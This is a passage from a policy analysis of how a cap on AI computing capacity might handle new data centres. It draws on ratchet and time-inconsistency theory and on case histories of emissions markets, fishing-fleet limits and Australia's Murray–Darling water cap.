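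These reassuring results all depend on a fixed total. If the regulator sets next year's total from this year's use, higher use raises the total, and nothing forces the price up to cancel the incentive. A company with idle chips could run them on work of little value just to raise its recorded use, and if every company did so, the next cap would be higher for all of them.

The same incentive exists before a cap begins. Suppose lawmakers spend a year debating a cap that will equal 20% of capacity on its starting date. If capacity grows from 100 units to 250 during that year, the starting cap rises from 20 units to 50, even if no one tries to take advantage of it. Any company that expects its allowance to depend on its installed chips also has a reason to rush its orders. Basing the cap and allowances on capacity at a past date would remove both problems, but companies with data centres under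 construction would object.

### Weitzman's factory

Under a planner's ratchet, good results bring a harder target, which encourages people to do less. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models how a factory weighs a bigger reward now against a harder target later.

A small example shows how strong the effect can be. A manager earns a bonus for every unit above the target, and each year the planner moves the target halfway towards the factory's latest output. Producing one extra unit this year only raises next year's target by half a unit, the following year's by a quarter, and so on. At an interest rate of 10%, the lost bonuses are worth five-sixths of the bonus earned today, so the manager in effect keeps only a sixth of it.

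In both Weitzman's factory and a scheme with updating, doing more this year raises next year's target or allowance. The factory manager holds back because a higher target is a burden, whereas a company under a cap expands to gain a higher allowance, which is an asset.

A compute cap could lead the same company both to hide efficiency gains and to use its full allowance every year. A developer that found a way to do its restricted work with half the compute might hide the discovery, since the regulator could respond by halving its allowance. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* describes a similar difficulty with new equipment in factories. Neither managers nor workers know at first how much a new machine can produce, so it makes sense to adjust the output standard as they learn. But workers who expect this have less reason to show what the machine can do. A regulator that has to learn from companies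 how much compute they need with each generation of chips would face the same problem.

### What the regulator does once the data centres exist

A regulator who sincerely intends to keep a cap may still have good reasons to loosen it later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made this problem, known as time inconsistency, famous in 1977. The best policy to announce may no longer be the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement.

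*Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Mash, Helm and Hepburn, 2003) gives the example of a carbon tax. A government sets a high tax so that firms will invest in clean technology. Once they have invested, the government can cut the tax to lower energy prices or win an election, and the clean plants will still be there. Firms that expect this won't invest. *Credible carbon policy* (Helm, Hepburn and Mash, 2003) says the problem arises because governments have several goals at once, energy investments are irreversible, and governments can go back on their commitments.

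Under a compute cap, the irreversible investment would often be the capacity that the cap was supposed to restrain. Refusing an allowance before construction makes a company abandon a plan, but refusing one afterwards leaves an expensive building unable to do the work it was built for, while workers, lenders and the local government all want it to operate. The company therefore knows before it starts building that its bargaining position will be much better once it has spent the money.

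Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build. Over its life, it would bring in $14 billion after running costs if it could do restricted work, but only $7 billion otherwise. A company with no allowance and no intention of buying one should still build if it thinks the government has more than a 43% chance of giving way. Other companies make the same calculation, and the more of them build, the harder it becomes for the government to refuse. Expecting a looser cap can therefore bring one about. If everyone expects the government to hold firm, nobody builds without an allowance, and the government never has to decide whether to give way.

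Most AI chips have other uses, so the company loses less if it builds the data centre and doesn't get an exemption. If the data centre could earn $9 billion from unrestricted work instead of $7 billion, the company would need only a 20% chance of an exemption to justify building it. This encourages companies to build ahead of the rules. But it also makes it easier for the government to refuse them, because the owner can't credibly threaten to leave the data centre idle, and the government can point out that the data centre has plenty of paying customers.

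The benefits of exemptions are also concentrated. Five free allowances at $4 million each are worth $20 million a year to one company, which is more than enough to pay for lobbyists. Any benefit of a tight AI cap is spread across the public, and very few people will read a rule about allowances for data centres.

Tradable allowances do give some holders a reason to oppose adding more, since each added allowance lowers the value of the existing ones. How strongly a holder objects depends on how much it plans to build. Suppose the regulator adds 10 allowances to a cap of 100 and distributes them in proportion to new capacity. A company with 30 of the original allowances and 40% of the new capacity ends up with 34 out of 110, so its share rises from 30% to about 31%. A company with 30 allowances and 10% of the new capacity ends up with 31, so its share falls to about 28%. The second company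 has a reason to defend the cap, but the fastest-growing companies, which probably have the most influence, would tend to support adding allowances.

### The case for letting some newcomers in

Much of this theory compares a flexible cap with a fixed cap that lasts, but a fixed cap may not last. In the earlier example, a cap fixed at 20% of today's capacity would leave only 1.3% of capacity for the restricted use after three years of growth at the current rate. The allowances that some companies got for free at the start would be worth a fortune, and each new competitor would have to buy from those companies. Prices for the products of the restricted work would rise. Newcomers could argue fairly convincingly that the government had created a cartel, and some customers would support them.

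In theory, the independence property means that newcomers aren't at a disadvantage in their day-to-day decisions, because existing holders give up the market price whenever they use an allowance instead of selling it. But a new company may not be able to borrow enough to buy allowances, and its rivals may refuse to sell. Ellerman criticizes allowances for new plants but accepts that they soften the effect of a carbon cap on product markets, and says this is one of the main reasons European governments adopted them.

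An allowance for newcomers could also make a cap more credible. Companies that expect a cap to collapse have more reason to prepare for its end than to adapt to it. If a modest allowance convinced them that the cap would last, they might take it more seriously than a stricter cap that they expected to collapse.

This case is stronger than one might expect, because repeal could lead to so much more restricted work. Suppose again that the cap starts at 20 units and that companies would use 60% of all capacity for the restricted work if the cap ended. After three years at the current growth rate, that share would be 938 units. Under a fixed total with an 80% chance of surviving until then, expected use is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 938, or about 204 units. The 5% additive rule would permit 93 units instead of 20, but expected use would be the same if the rule raised the chance of survival from 80% to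 87%.

This doesn't justify every kind of flexibility. A share cap of 20% would permit 313 units after three years, so even if that cap were certain to survive, it would do worse than the fixed total. The comparison also changes if the danger begins at a particular amount of compute. If that amount were 50 units, the 5% rule would permit it within three years without any repeal, whereas the fixed total would have an 80% chance of preventing it.

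A small additive allowance might also not relieve much pressure. Under the 5% rule, the permitted share of capacity still falls from 20% to 6% in three years, so most of the companies that would have campaigned against the fixed total would still have a reason to. Having obtained 5%, they might ask for 10%. A set-aside or a regular auction would at least address the complaint that newcomers can't get in, and wouldn't raise the total. The case for additive allowances therefore depends on whether the cap would survive with them but not with a set-aside or an auction. That may well be true in an industry growing this quickly, where existing companies would have to give up a large part of their allowances every year to make room, but theory alone can't settle it.

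### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

A rising total is compatible with both accounts. In one, allowances for newcomers encourage firms to build, and the new capacity then forces regulators to make further concessions. In the other, the cap would not survive without the allowances.

The order of events, and what follows the first concession, would help to distinguish the flexibility argument from the erosion argument. If regulators loosen caps mainly after companies have finished plants without allowances for them, sunk investment is probably driving the change. If regulators set out the room for newcomers in advance and later building stays within it, flexibility looks more like a successful bargain. After the first concession, demands for more should die down if the flexibility argument is right, and governments should sometimes be able to tighten the cap again. If the erosion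 argument is right, another round of exemptions should follow, probably larger because there is now more capacity to accommodate.

The subsidy theory predicts more construction where a new plant receives more allowances, controlling for local costs and demand. Europe's 25 national plans provided a range of rules to compare. The theory also predicts that companies will hurry to install capacity before a baseline date and keep old plants open until just after they receive their next allowances. If construction doesn't respond to these rules, the allowances are mostly a gift to companies that would have built anyway, and the feedback loop under an additive rule is weak.

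The survival rates of caps that admit newcomers and caps that exclude them are hard to compare, because governments choose the rules and may offer newcomers the most room in industries where opposition is already strongest. Caps that admit newcomers could then collapse often even if flexibility helps them last. A better comparison would be between similar industries with similar growth and lobbying but different rules.

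The two accounts could also both be right, if caps with room for newcomers last longer and permit more use each year. In that case, the best comparison is total use over the whole period, including any years after a repeal. The strongest evidence against the flexibility argument would be a cap whose total stayed fixed for many years in a fast-growing industry while newcomers entered by buying allowances.

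## Emissions markets: what happened when new plants arrived

The closest case to such a cap is the American programme for sulphur dioxide, the main gas behind acid rain. Congress created it in 1990, and most power plants built since then have had to get their allowances from other holders. It is an easier test than AI would be, because electricity never grew nearly as fast. Three other schemes admitted new plants on different terms. The EU's carbon market reserved allowances for them, American rules for areas with polluted air required them to arrange emissions cuts elsewhere, and China's carbon market gives plants allowances based on how much they produce.

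### American sulphur dioxide: newcomers buy

The programme covered 261 of the dirtiest generating units from 1995 and almost all fossil-fuel power plants from 2000. One allowance lets its holder emit one ton of sulfur dioxide, in the year of issue or later. The U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units* limits the allowances that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can issue to 8.90 million tons a year from 2000, apart from some listed bonuses. New units, which the U.S. Code's *Acid Deposition Control* defines as those that began commercial operation on or after 15 November 1990, get no allocation. Their owners may buy allowances from anyone who has them, and can't legally emit more than those allowances cover.

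Congress made exceptions for plants that were already under development. The U.S. Code's *Phase II sulfur dioxide requirements* gives eleven listed units a total of 72,879 allowances a year, about 0.8% of the limit. Other units received allowances by formula if they started up between October 1990 and the end of 1992, or if construction had begun by the end of 1990 and they were running by the end of 1995. The formula assumed an emission rate of at most 0.30 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of fuel, a quarter of the 1.2 pounds used for most of the older, dirtier plants.

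These were concessions to owners who had already spent their money, as the theory of time inconsistency would predict. But they had a closing date, and the total didn't rise to make room for them. If the law's allocations added up to more than 8.90 million allowances, EPA had to cut every plant's basic allocation by the same percentage.

*The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 1998) traces how that clause came about. Schmalensee had worked on the administration's proposals, and Joskow had sat on EPA's advisory committee. Senate negotiators added the clause early because requests for special treatment were piling up, and nobody objected. It was called a "ratchet", a third meaning of the word, because it scaled down everyone's allocation to fit the total.

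The clause turned out to matter a great deal. When EPA added up the basic allocations in 1992, they came to 9.876 million tons, and the clause reduced them to 8.90 million. Without it, the basic limit would have been 11% higher from the start. The clause didn't affect the bonuses, but even with those included, it cut the total by about 9.6%. Most of the people involved had expected less than 5%. The legislators had evidently lost track of how much they had promised, which suggests that a cap set by adding up individual concessions would have surprised them too.

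The law has about 30 separate provisions for allocations from 2000 onward, and some of these concessions are very narrow. One applies to small old units whose owner has between 250 and 450 megawatts of fossil-fuel steam capacity and fewer than 78,000 customers. Joskow and Schmalensee found two such units, both belonging to the city of Springfield, Missouri. Another gives up to 40,000 extra allowances a year to plants in states whose population grew by more than 25% between 1980 and 1988 and which had over 30 gigawatts of generating capacity. Only Florida qualified. This provision made room for growth, but only up to its fixed limit, and plants in other states received fewer allowances as a result, through the common cut.

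Some allowances were exempt from the cut. Old plants in ten mostly Midwestern and Southern states share 50,000 a year outside the limit, with no end date. Plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio shared another 200,000 a year from 1995 to 1999, under a provision that negotiators added late. The law also provided up to 530,000 bonus allowances a year from 2000 to 2009. Joskow and Schmalensee put the resulting total at about 9.4 million a year until 2009 and 8.95 million afterwards. Since the extra amounts and their dates were in the law from the start, they don't count as erosion in the sense used here. They also went to existing plants, so new plants weren't the reason for them.

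#### Who made room

Joskow and Schmalensee compared what each type of plant had emitted, mostly in 1985 to 1987, with what it received for 2000 to 2009.

| Type of unit | Baseline emissions (thousand tons) | Yearly allowances (thousand) | Allowances as a share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty (1.2 pounds or more) | 13,004 | 4,745 | 36% |
| Moderate | 2,793 | 3,186 | 114% |
| Clean (under 0.6 pounds) | 363 | 864 | 238% |
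| Started up 1986–1990 | 230 | 209 | 91% |
| Planned, exempt and other | 305 | 135 | 44% |
| All | 16,695 | 9,139 | 55% |

The dirty plants gave up 8.3 million tons, more than the whole reduction of 7.6 million, because clean and moderate plants received more than they had been emitting. The figure in the second-last row is low partly because Congress exempted some of those units from the programme. For instance, independent power producers that already had sales agreements in November 1990 could stay outside it if they met certain conditions. Exemption is more generous to newcomers than free allowances, and it leaves those units' emissions out of the capped total.

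Newcomers worried that existing utilities would refuse to sell them allowances, and some utilities had said during the debates that companies would hoard them. Congress responded by requiring that a small share be sold each year. EPA withholds 2.8% of each unit's allowances, about 250,000 a year in total, sells them in an auction open to anyone, and returns the money to those units. The total number of allowances stays the same and existing holders get the market price, but they can't shut newcomers out completely.

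The law also lets owners keep the allowances of plants they close. This doesn't raise the total, because a replacement plant gets no allocation of its own, though it can look silly in individual cases. Two Wisconsin units that had shut in 1988 were listed for the programme's first phase, so their owners received allowances for plants that no longer ran. The danger described earlier, of an old chip and its replacement both carrying permission, arises only if a scheme lets owners keep permission for retired chips and also grants it for new ones.

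#### Why the record flatters the rule

Sulphur dioxide emissions from the power plants in EPA's programmes were 852,000 tons in 2022, 93% below their 1995 level, according to EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2024). Every facility in the sulphur dioxide programme held enough allowances that year, according to EPA's *Progress Report* (2023). So the cap held even though new plants entered, and emissions fell to about a tenth of the cap.

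The rule for new plants explains little of this. New coal plants had been subject to separate emission standards since the 1970s, and those built after 1978 had to fit "scrubbers", which remove sulphur from the exhaust gases. Gas-fired plants emit almost no sulphur dioxide. A typical new plant therefore needed few allowances for its size and could buy them without leaving other plants short. A new data centre has no equivalent of a scrubber, because it is built to do more computation.

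Cuts by existing plants also became cheaper for reasons outside the programme. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, attribute a substantial part of the programme's cost-effectiveness to the unplanned effect of earlier railway deregulation. Cheaper freight let more plants burn low-sulphur coal from the West. Later regulations on mercury and on pollution that crosses state lines reduced emissions further, and EPA's *Progress Report* (2024) also mentions wider industry trends.

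The cap now hardly restrains anyone. Up to 2006, allowance prices had ranged from $70 to $1,600 (Ellerman 2006). In the 2023 auction, Prairie State Generating Company bid two cents each for 125,000 allowances that it couldn't use until 2030 (EPA 2023). Two years later, bids were down to one cent and the whole auction raised $2,500 (EPA 2025). A company building a plant today still has to obtain allowances, but they cost almost nothing.

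Emissions can therefore rise a long way without breaking the cap. Coal plants' emissions rose by more than 18%, from about 597,000 tons in 2024 to 705,000 in 2025, according to EPA data reported in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (Reilly, 2026). Experts interviewed for the article pointed to growing demand for electricity, including from new computing centres, and the government had also forced some plants to stay open past their retirement dates. Even after the increase, coal plants emitted only about 8% of what the 1990 law permits. A fixed cap can hold for decades but stop constraining anything if technology and other rules bring actual use far below it and nobody lowers it.

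EPA's later programmes for pollution that crosses state lines try to deal with this. They reserve some allowances for new units and give existing units whatever the new ones don't take (EPA 2024). A 2021 revision also began to adjust the budgets when plants retire, so that a closure can shrink the cap instead of leaving spare allowances. A 2023 revision went further, with budgets that would change as the fleet changed. The Supreme Court suspended that revision in June 2024, and by March 2026 EPA was taking the first steps to withdraw it, so it proved easier to dislodge than the 1990 limit, which no longer cost anyone anything.

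### The EU: free allowances from a reserve

The EU's carbon market began in 2005 with about 11,400 installations, compared with 3,000 in the American programme. Congress had written the American allocations into law, but in the EU each of the 25 member states drew up its own allocation plan for the Commission to review. Each plan included a reserve for newcomers. In the US, only a few states had tried such reserves, in a programme for nitrogen oxides.

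National governments had a reason to give new plants free allowances. If France made a new factory buy its allowances and Spain gave them away, the factory might go to Spain. *New Entrant Allocation in the Nordic Energy Sectors*, which drew on interviews with officials and companies, described the treatment of newcomers as one of the most contentious issues in the scheme. It recommended that the Nordic countries stop giving free allowances to new energy plants, provided that they also changed the rules for existing plants and closures so that newcomers weren't at a disadvantage. Its second choice was a common Nordic formula. Either option would have required neighbouring countries to act together, which is presumably why separate national plans had produced neither.

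The reserves were part of each country's total, and some governments planned for a reserve running out. Germany and Italy intended to buy allowances on the market and pass them to newcomers. This would not have raised the European total, but it would have given every later newcomer a claim on public money.

The free allowances also affected what companies built. Germany based them on fuel, giving a new coal plant allowances for up to 750 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and a new gas plant 365. At €20 a tonne, the allowances were worth €15 per megawatt-hour to the coal plant and about €7 to the gas plant, roughly what each would have to pay for its emissions. A company choosing between them could therefore almost ignore the carbon price. Companies planned many new coal plants in Germany in those years, but gas was expensive and many old plants needed replacing, so it is hard to say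 how many of the projects the allowances caused.

Once a plant had its allocation, the Commission didn't let governments adjust it to actual production. Ellerman notes that Germany challenged this in court because it wanted to take allowances back from newcomers that produced less than they had predicted. In any allocation based on capacity, a fixed grant keeps the incentive to cut emissions, but it also rewards a company for overestimating how much its plant will run.

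The EU stopped giving most power plants free allowances in 2013, apart from a transitional exception for some poorer member states, and replaced the national reserves with a single European one for industry. The new reserve was originally 5% of all allowances for 2013 to 2020, or about 780 million. The EU sold 300 million of them to pay for carbon capture and renewable energy projects, which left the 480.2 million mentioned earlier. Of the allowances that newcomers left unclaimed, 200 million went towards the newcomers' reserve for 2021 to 2030, and most of the rest went into the Market Stability Reserve, which takes surplus allowances off the market.

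Carrying the 200 million unused allowances forward didn't break the earlier cap, which had included them. But it kept them available when the EU could have cancelled them. An unused set-aside is harmless only if someone decides in advance what happens to it.

#### Where the European surplus came from

The market had a large surplus for most of its first fifteen years. Most of that surplus had causes other than the reserves for newcomers.

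The surplus in the first period came largely from the baselines. Governments had poor data on individual installations' emissions and relied on companies' own figures and forecasts. When the first verified numbers came out in 2006, allocations for 2005 turned out to exceed emissions by roughly 4%. The allowance price fell sharply and was close to zero by 2007, since companies couldn't carry allowances into the next period.

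In the second period, from 2008 to 2012, the recession caused much of the surplus of allowances. Emissions fell by more than 11% in 2009 alone, but the total number of allowances had been fixed beforehand. Companies could also meet part of their obligations with credits from projects outside the EU, and they used more than a billion of them. Each credit let a company emit a tonne in Europe on top of the allowances in circulation. By the start of 2013 the surplus had reached about 2 billion allowances, and the credits used equalled about half of that.

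Even if newcomers had claimed none of the 480.2 million allowances in the reserve and the EU had sold them all, they would have made up less than a quarter of that surplus. Newcomers' free allowances probably added some capacity, and unclaimed ones added some supply. But it was the outside credits that raised permitted emissions above the adopted total, because they came from outside the cap, as an additive allowance does. The law set the limit on credits, so this increase was planned too, though few people expected companies to use so many in a recession.

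### Offsets in polluted areas: newcomers retire more than they add

The Clean Air Act also has an older and stricter rule for new factories and power plants. If an area fails to meet a national air-quality standard, a large new source of the pollutant can open there only if its owner secures reductions from other sources. For the pollutants that form ozone, the 1990 amendments require a higher ratio of reductions to new emissions where the air is worse.

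| Ozone problem | Tons to retire per new ton | Share of credited cuts that must be real for the total not to rise |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.1 | 91% |
| Moderate | 1.15 | 87% |
| Serious | 1.2 | 83% |
| Severe | 1.3 | 77% |
| Extreme | 1.5 | 67% |

A new refinery emitting 100 tons a year in a severe area therefore has to arrange cuts of 130 tons. There is no overall cap, but each large new plant must arrange cuts greater than its own emissions. In theory, total emissions fall whenever one opens, and its owner pays for the reduction.

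The last column of the table, one divided by the ratio, matters because the doubts about offsets concern whether the cuts are real. Regulators require a credited reduction to be permanent, enforceable, measurable and "surplus", meaning that no other rule already required it. They find it much harder to check whether the reduction would have happened anyway. If a furniture factory was going to close next year for lack of orders, a newcomer using its credits can emit permanently in exchange for one year's cut. Credits can also come from the gap between what a plant's permit allowed and what it emitted, even though nobody's emissions have fallen. At a ratio of 1.2, about one credited ton in six can be not real before total emissions rise, and far fewer if the local regulator's clean-air plan already counted on old plants closing.

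Small sources can escape the requirement, and so can favoured ones if the regulator supplies their credits. The air district for the Los Angeles region kept its own account of credits from closures and used it to cover hospitals, public services and small businesses. When it tried to open the account to new power plants, environmental groups sued, and in 2008 a state court blocked the plan. In 2009 California's legislature passed a law directing the district to supply credits for one power plant, Sentinel, near Palm Springs. The plant's owner no longer had to find a company willing to cut emissions, although the formal ratio hadn't changed.

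Rules that are stricter only for newcomers also protect incumbents. Joskow and Schmalensee describe this effect in the emission standards of the 1970s, which applied only to new plants and so gave utilities a strong reason to extend the lives of old, dirty ones. An offset ratio above one has a similar effect, although it lets the owner of an old plant earn something by closing it.

A retirement rule for chips would almost immediately raise the same question as the furniture factory, because companies scrap old chips anyway as better ones arrive. If the rule counted chips by number, the ratio would have to be far above 1.5 to keep total computing power from rising. If it counted them by computing power, the retired chips would offset only a small part of each new shipment.

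### China: the total follows production

China's national carbon market started trading in July 2021, at first only for power plants. It doesn't begin with a total. The government sets a benchmark, an amount of carbon dioxide per unit of electricity for each type of plant, and a plant's allowances are its actual output multiplied by the benchmark. This is output-based allocation:

total allowances = the sum of (benchmark × output) over all plants

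A new plant therefore gets allowances as soon as it produces, and no existing plant gives up any. If output grows by 6% in a year and the government tightens the benchmarks by 1%, the permitted total rises by about 5%. This differs slightly from an additive allowance for capacity, because the allowances depend on output. A company that builds a plant and leaves it idle gets no allowances, and a new plant that takes customers from an old one of the same type doesn't change the total. The total rises with electricity demand, and new plants contribute to the rise to the extent that they help meet that demand.

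The rule lowers the cost of an extra unit of production. Suppose a plant emits 0.90 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the benchmark is 0.85, and an allowance costs $10. Under a fixed allocation, another megawatt-hour costs the plant $9 in allowances. Under China's rule, the plant receives 0.85 more allowances for that megawatt-hour, so it pays only for the other 0.05 tonnes, or 50 cents. It still saves $10 for every tonne it avoids by running more efficiently, but it has almost no reason to produce less. A plant that emits less than the benchmark makes money from the scheme on every unit it sells and may well produce more.

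Lawrence Goulder and colleagues modelled China's power-sector scheme and compared it with an ordinary cap-and-trade system that reaches the same emissions. In their central case, China's scheme cost about 47% more. It discourages companies from cutting emissions by producing less, and some generators in the simulations produced more because of it. Electricity prices also rise less under the scheme, which is a political advantage. Because the comparison holds emissions equal, the 47% is the extra cost of subsidising output. It doesn't measure how much the permitted total would rise if demand grew faster than the government expected.

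The emissions covered by the scheme grew from about 4.5 billion tonnes a year in its first compliance period, for 2019 and 2020, to more than 5 billion in its second. Some of the increase came from recovery after the pandemic and some from changes in which plants were covered, but the rule would have allowed it even if every added tonne had come from new plants. The scheme was meant to reduce emissions per unit of output, so a rising total doesn't break any promise the government made.

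China is now changing that promise. In 2025 the government extended the market to steel, cement and aluminium, and that August it announced that it would introduce absolute caps from 2027, starting with industries whose emissions are relatively stable. By 2030 it intends to have a market based on absolute caps, with a mix of free and paid allowances. China set no fixed total while its industries were growing fast, and it plans to set one first where growth has already stopped. That is a plausible way to get a cap adopted, but it means the cap will take effect after most of the new plants have been built.

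### What the comparison can show

| Scheme | How a new plant gets in | What happened to the permitted total | Who made room |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sulphur dioxide | Buys allowances, unless it was under way by 1990 | About 9.4 million tons a year to 2009, then 8.95 million, as planned | Existing plants, above all dirty coal plants |
| EU carbon market | Free allowances from a reserve inside the cap | Fell as planned from 2013, but outside credits had added over a billion tonnes | Existing installations, in advance |
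| US offsets | Retires 1.1 to 1.5 tons for each new ton | No overall total; falls if the credited cuts are real | Other sources, paid by the newcomer |
| China's carbon market | Allowances in proportion to output | From about 4.5 billion to over 5 billion tonnes a year | Nobody, unless benchmarks tighten |

The permitted total in each scheme is on record and was roughly what the scheme's rule implied. The pro rata clause cut the American allocations by nearly a million tons, and China's total rose with output. Both effects are clear without knowing what would have happened otherwise. The American case is also good evidence that lawmakers can make special deals with newcomers, and with many others, without raising the total, if they agree beforehand that everyone's share will shrink to fit.

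The comparison is much weaker evidence of what the rules caused, because governments didn't choose them at random. China was building power plants quickly when it tied allowances to output, and Congress set a fixed total for an industry that was growing slowly and could cut emissions cheaply. Natural gas prices, rail freight costs, the 2009 recession and other environmental laws also affected emissions during the same period. We can therefore learn very little from the fall in American sulphur dioxide emissions about whether making new plants buy allowances helps a cap hold, and China's growth doesn't show that output-based allowances led it to build new plants.

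The record does count against one simple version of the erosion argument, that a first allowance for newcomers leads to ever larger ones. The American exceptions ended in 1995, as the law had specified, and European newcomers left most of their reserve unclaimed. The largest additions to what companies could emit in those two schemes went to existing plants, through bonuses, generous baselines and outside credits. On this evidence, anyone designing a compute cap would worry at least as much about existing data centres as about new ones.

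But neither scheme had many newcomers. In the American data, all units started since 1986 or still planned, including exempt ones, made up 3.2% of baseline emissions. By contrast, chips added in a single year made up about three-fifths of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year. If newcomers received allowances in proportion to their share of capacity, a 5% reserve would last about 20 months in an industry growing by 3% a year. At the current growth rate of AI hardware, which multiplies capacity by 2.5 each year, it would last about three weeks.

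## Case histories: fishing fleets, river water, ozone-depleting chemicals and oil quotas

Governments have capped many things besides emissions. The EU limits the size of its fishing fleet, and Australia limits how much water people take from its largest river system. Nearly every country has agreed to stop making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and a group of oil producers sets quotas for its members. The rules for new capacity differ in each case, and they explain only part of how the total changed.

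### Fishing fleets: new boats must replace old ones

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1380/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) caps each country's fleet by gross tonnage, which reflects a ship's enclosed volume, and by engine power in kilowatts. A new boat can enter a fleet only after at least the same amount of capacity has left it, an offset ratio of one to one. If a government pays an owner to scrap a boat, nobody may replace that capacity, so every subsidised scrapping permanently lowers the limit.

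Countries have nearly always stayed within their limits. A few exceeded them by less than 1%, mostly in the first two years or just after joining the EU, according to the Commission's findings for 2003 to 2017, which the European Parliament's *Common fisheries policy (CFP)* summarises. In most countries the fleet then shrank further and further below its ceiling. By January 2018, the unused room equalled 25.6% of the mainland fleet's tonnage and 16.1% of its engine power, according to the European Parliament. Owners couldn't have used all of it, because subsidised scrapping had lowered the real limits. The EU had 68,863 fishing vessels in 2024, 13.6% fewer than in 2014, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *Declining EU fleet signals fading fishing industry*.

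Europe's fleet might have stopped growing even without a ceiling. Rousseau, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of global marine fishing fleets and the response of fished resources*, found that fishing capacity had more than doubled since 1950 in all but the most industrialised regions.

The registers also don't record how much a boat can catch. Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly examined more than 50 studies for a 2019 paper and found that satellite navigation, fish finders, echo-sounders and acoustic cameras had raised vessels' ability to catch fish by an average of 2% a year, according to SeafoodSource's *Study technological creep doubles commercial fishing capacity every 35 years pressuring stocks*. At that rate, a fleet's fishing power doubles in 35 years with the same number of boats. Fisheries managers usually ignore this "technological creep", according to UBC, the Canadian university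 where the two researchers work.

If the gain of 2% a year applied to Europe, each remaining boat would have had 22% more fishing power in 2024 than in 2014. The fleet was shrinking slowly, so if the boats that left were typical, it could still have caught about 5% more in 2024. The true figure would be higher if the boats that left were mostly old and weak, and lower if European boats improved more slowly than the average. AI chips improve much faster, and at the rate given earlier their performance doubles in about a year and a half.

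Some of the engine power on the registers is also wrong. For a 2019 study commissioned by the European Commission, inspectors tested engines on 68 vessels in 14 countries. In 51% of the tests, the engine exceeded its certified power, according to Agence Europe's *An external Commission study recommends improving engine power verification of vessels*, and some countries had no system for checking engines. The campaign group Oceana (2025) examined 50 vessels in the Spanish Mediterranean and concluded that 94% appeared to have fraudulent engines. Their certified power totalled 14,393 horsepower, but their actual power was 32,980, or 2.3 times as much, according to Oceanographic's *Engine fraud is undermining Spanish sustainable fishing efforts*.

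Neither group of vessels is a random sample of the European fleet, and Oceana chose types of fishing that need strong engines. Understated power also doesn't prove that real power grew, since a constant error would leave the trend unchanged. But Journalismfund Europe reports that fishermen described a race for faster and more powerful boats that began around the 1980s, so the gap between certified and real power probably widened while governments were trying to limit the fleet. The entry rule gives owners a reason to understate power, because every certified kilowatt has to come from a boat leaving the fleet. Oceana has asked Spain to regulate what it describes as a speculative market in horsepower.

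The Commission's evaluators judged the scheme "fit for purpose" as a way to stop capacity from growing, provided that governments measured tonnage and engine power accurately. According to EU Reporter, the Commission later published two guidance documents to address the shortcomings that the 2019 engine study found.

The rule also burdens honest owners. A larger crew cabin adds to gross tonnage just as a larger fish hold does, and the evaluation reported complaints that the scheme left too little room for modernisation, safety and working conditions. A smaller fleet has also not been enough to protect the fish. In 2026 the EU agency CINEA concluded in its *Study on the European Union's fishing fleet* that capacity had declined but was still out of balance with the available resources.

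### River water: a cap tied to the works of one year

Australia capped water use rather than the equipment used to take water. The Murray–Darling Basin covers about a seventh of the country and supplies water to much of its irrigated farmland. Diversions from the basin's rivers roughly tripled in the fifty years to 1994. In June 1995 an official audit found that diversions had grown by 8% in six years and could grow by about another 15% if all licence holders used their licences in full. The ministers responsible imposed an interim cap that month and made it permanent in 1997.

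They didn't set the cap at the volume that people had taken in 1993/94. Rainfall varies so much in the basin that a fixed volume would have been generous in some years and impossible in others. They chose the volume that the dams, pumps, irrigated land and operating rules of 1993/94 would have taken in the weather of the year in question:

cap in year t = diversions (development of 1993/94, weather of year t)

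Computer models calculate this volume after each season, and auditors compare it with what irrigators took. The cap changes with the weather, but these changes don't count as erosion in the sense used here, because the rule specifies the total for any year's weather. A new dam doesn't raise the cap, so a farmer who builds one has to fill it with water that someone else gives up.

#### Exceptions for new works

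The cap included some additive allowances, but each was for a named project or state, and together they changed the basin's total very little. New South Wales was already enlarging Pindari Dam when the cap was introduced, and negotiators made an allowance for it. Victoria received about 22 billion litres a year for Lake Mokoan, roughly 0.2% of the approximately 11,000 billion litres the basin's users normally diverted. South Australia, which had restrained its own growth for decades, could use more of the entitlements it had already issued.

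Queensland was a bigger problem because its irrigation industry was younger than in the other states and its government wanted to finish its water plans before accepting a cap. Irrigators in southern Queensland kept building very large private reservoirs until the state imposed a moratorium in about 2000. Much of the basin's new capacity in the late 1990s therefore appeared where no final cap yet applied. Irrigators may have hurried to build before the rules took effect, as the theory of baselines predicts, but profitable cotton and suitable land could also explain the building.

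#### Licences that nobody had been using

The audit's warning about another 15% concerned people who already held licences. Before the cap, irrigators were using only about two-thirds of the water their licences allowed. Australians call an unused licence a "sleeper" and a partly used one a "dozer". These licences did no harm while the water went unused, but governments were encouraging irrigators to trade water and the cap made water scarcer, so sleepers became worth selling to people who would use them.

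Suppose a valley has a cap of 100 units and licences for 150, of which irrigators use 100. If owners who have never used their licences sell 10 units to active farms, use tends to rise to 110. The state then has to reduce everyone's seasonal allocation by about 9% to get back to 100. This keeps total use at the cap, but farmers who have always used their full licences lose water to people who have never used any, and they complained bitterly. The cut works like the clause that scaled down everyone's sulphur allowances in the American programme, except that it can happen again each year as more unused licences come into use.

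Cuts of this kind work best below large dams, where officials decide how much water to release, and are harder to make on rivers where irrigators pump whenever the water is high enough. The Barwon–Darling in New South Wales is mostly of the second type, and its users exceeded their cap by enough to trigger special audits.

#### Water outside the count

The cap applied to water taken from rivers, so irrigators could turn to wells. Groundwater use grew, and in 2008 the national research agency CSIRO estimated that groundwater made up about 16% of the basin's water use. About a quarter of the water pumped from the ground would eventually come from the rivers, because lower water tables draw more water down through the riverbeds. Some of the saving in the capped rivers was therefore temporary. Small farm dams and tree plantations also catch rain before it reaches a river, and the states hardly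 controlled either.

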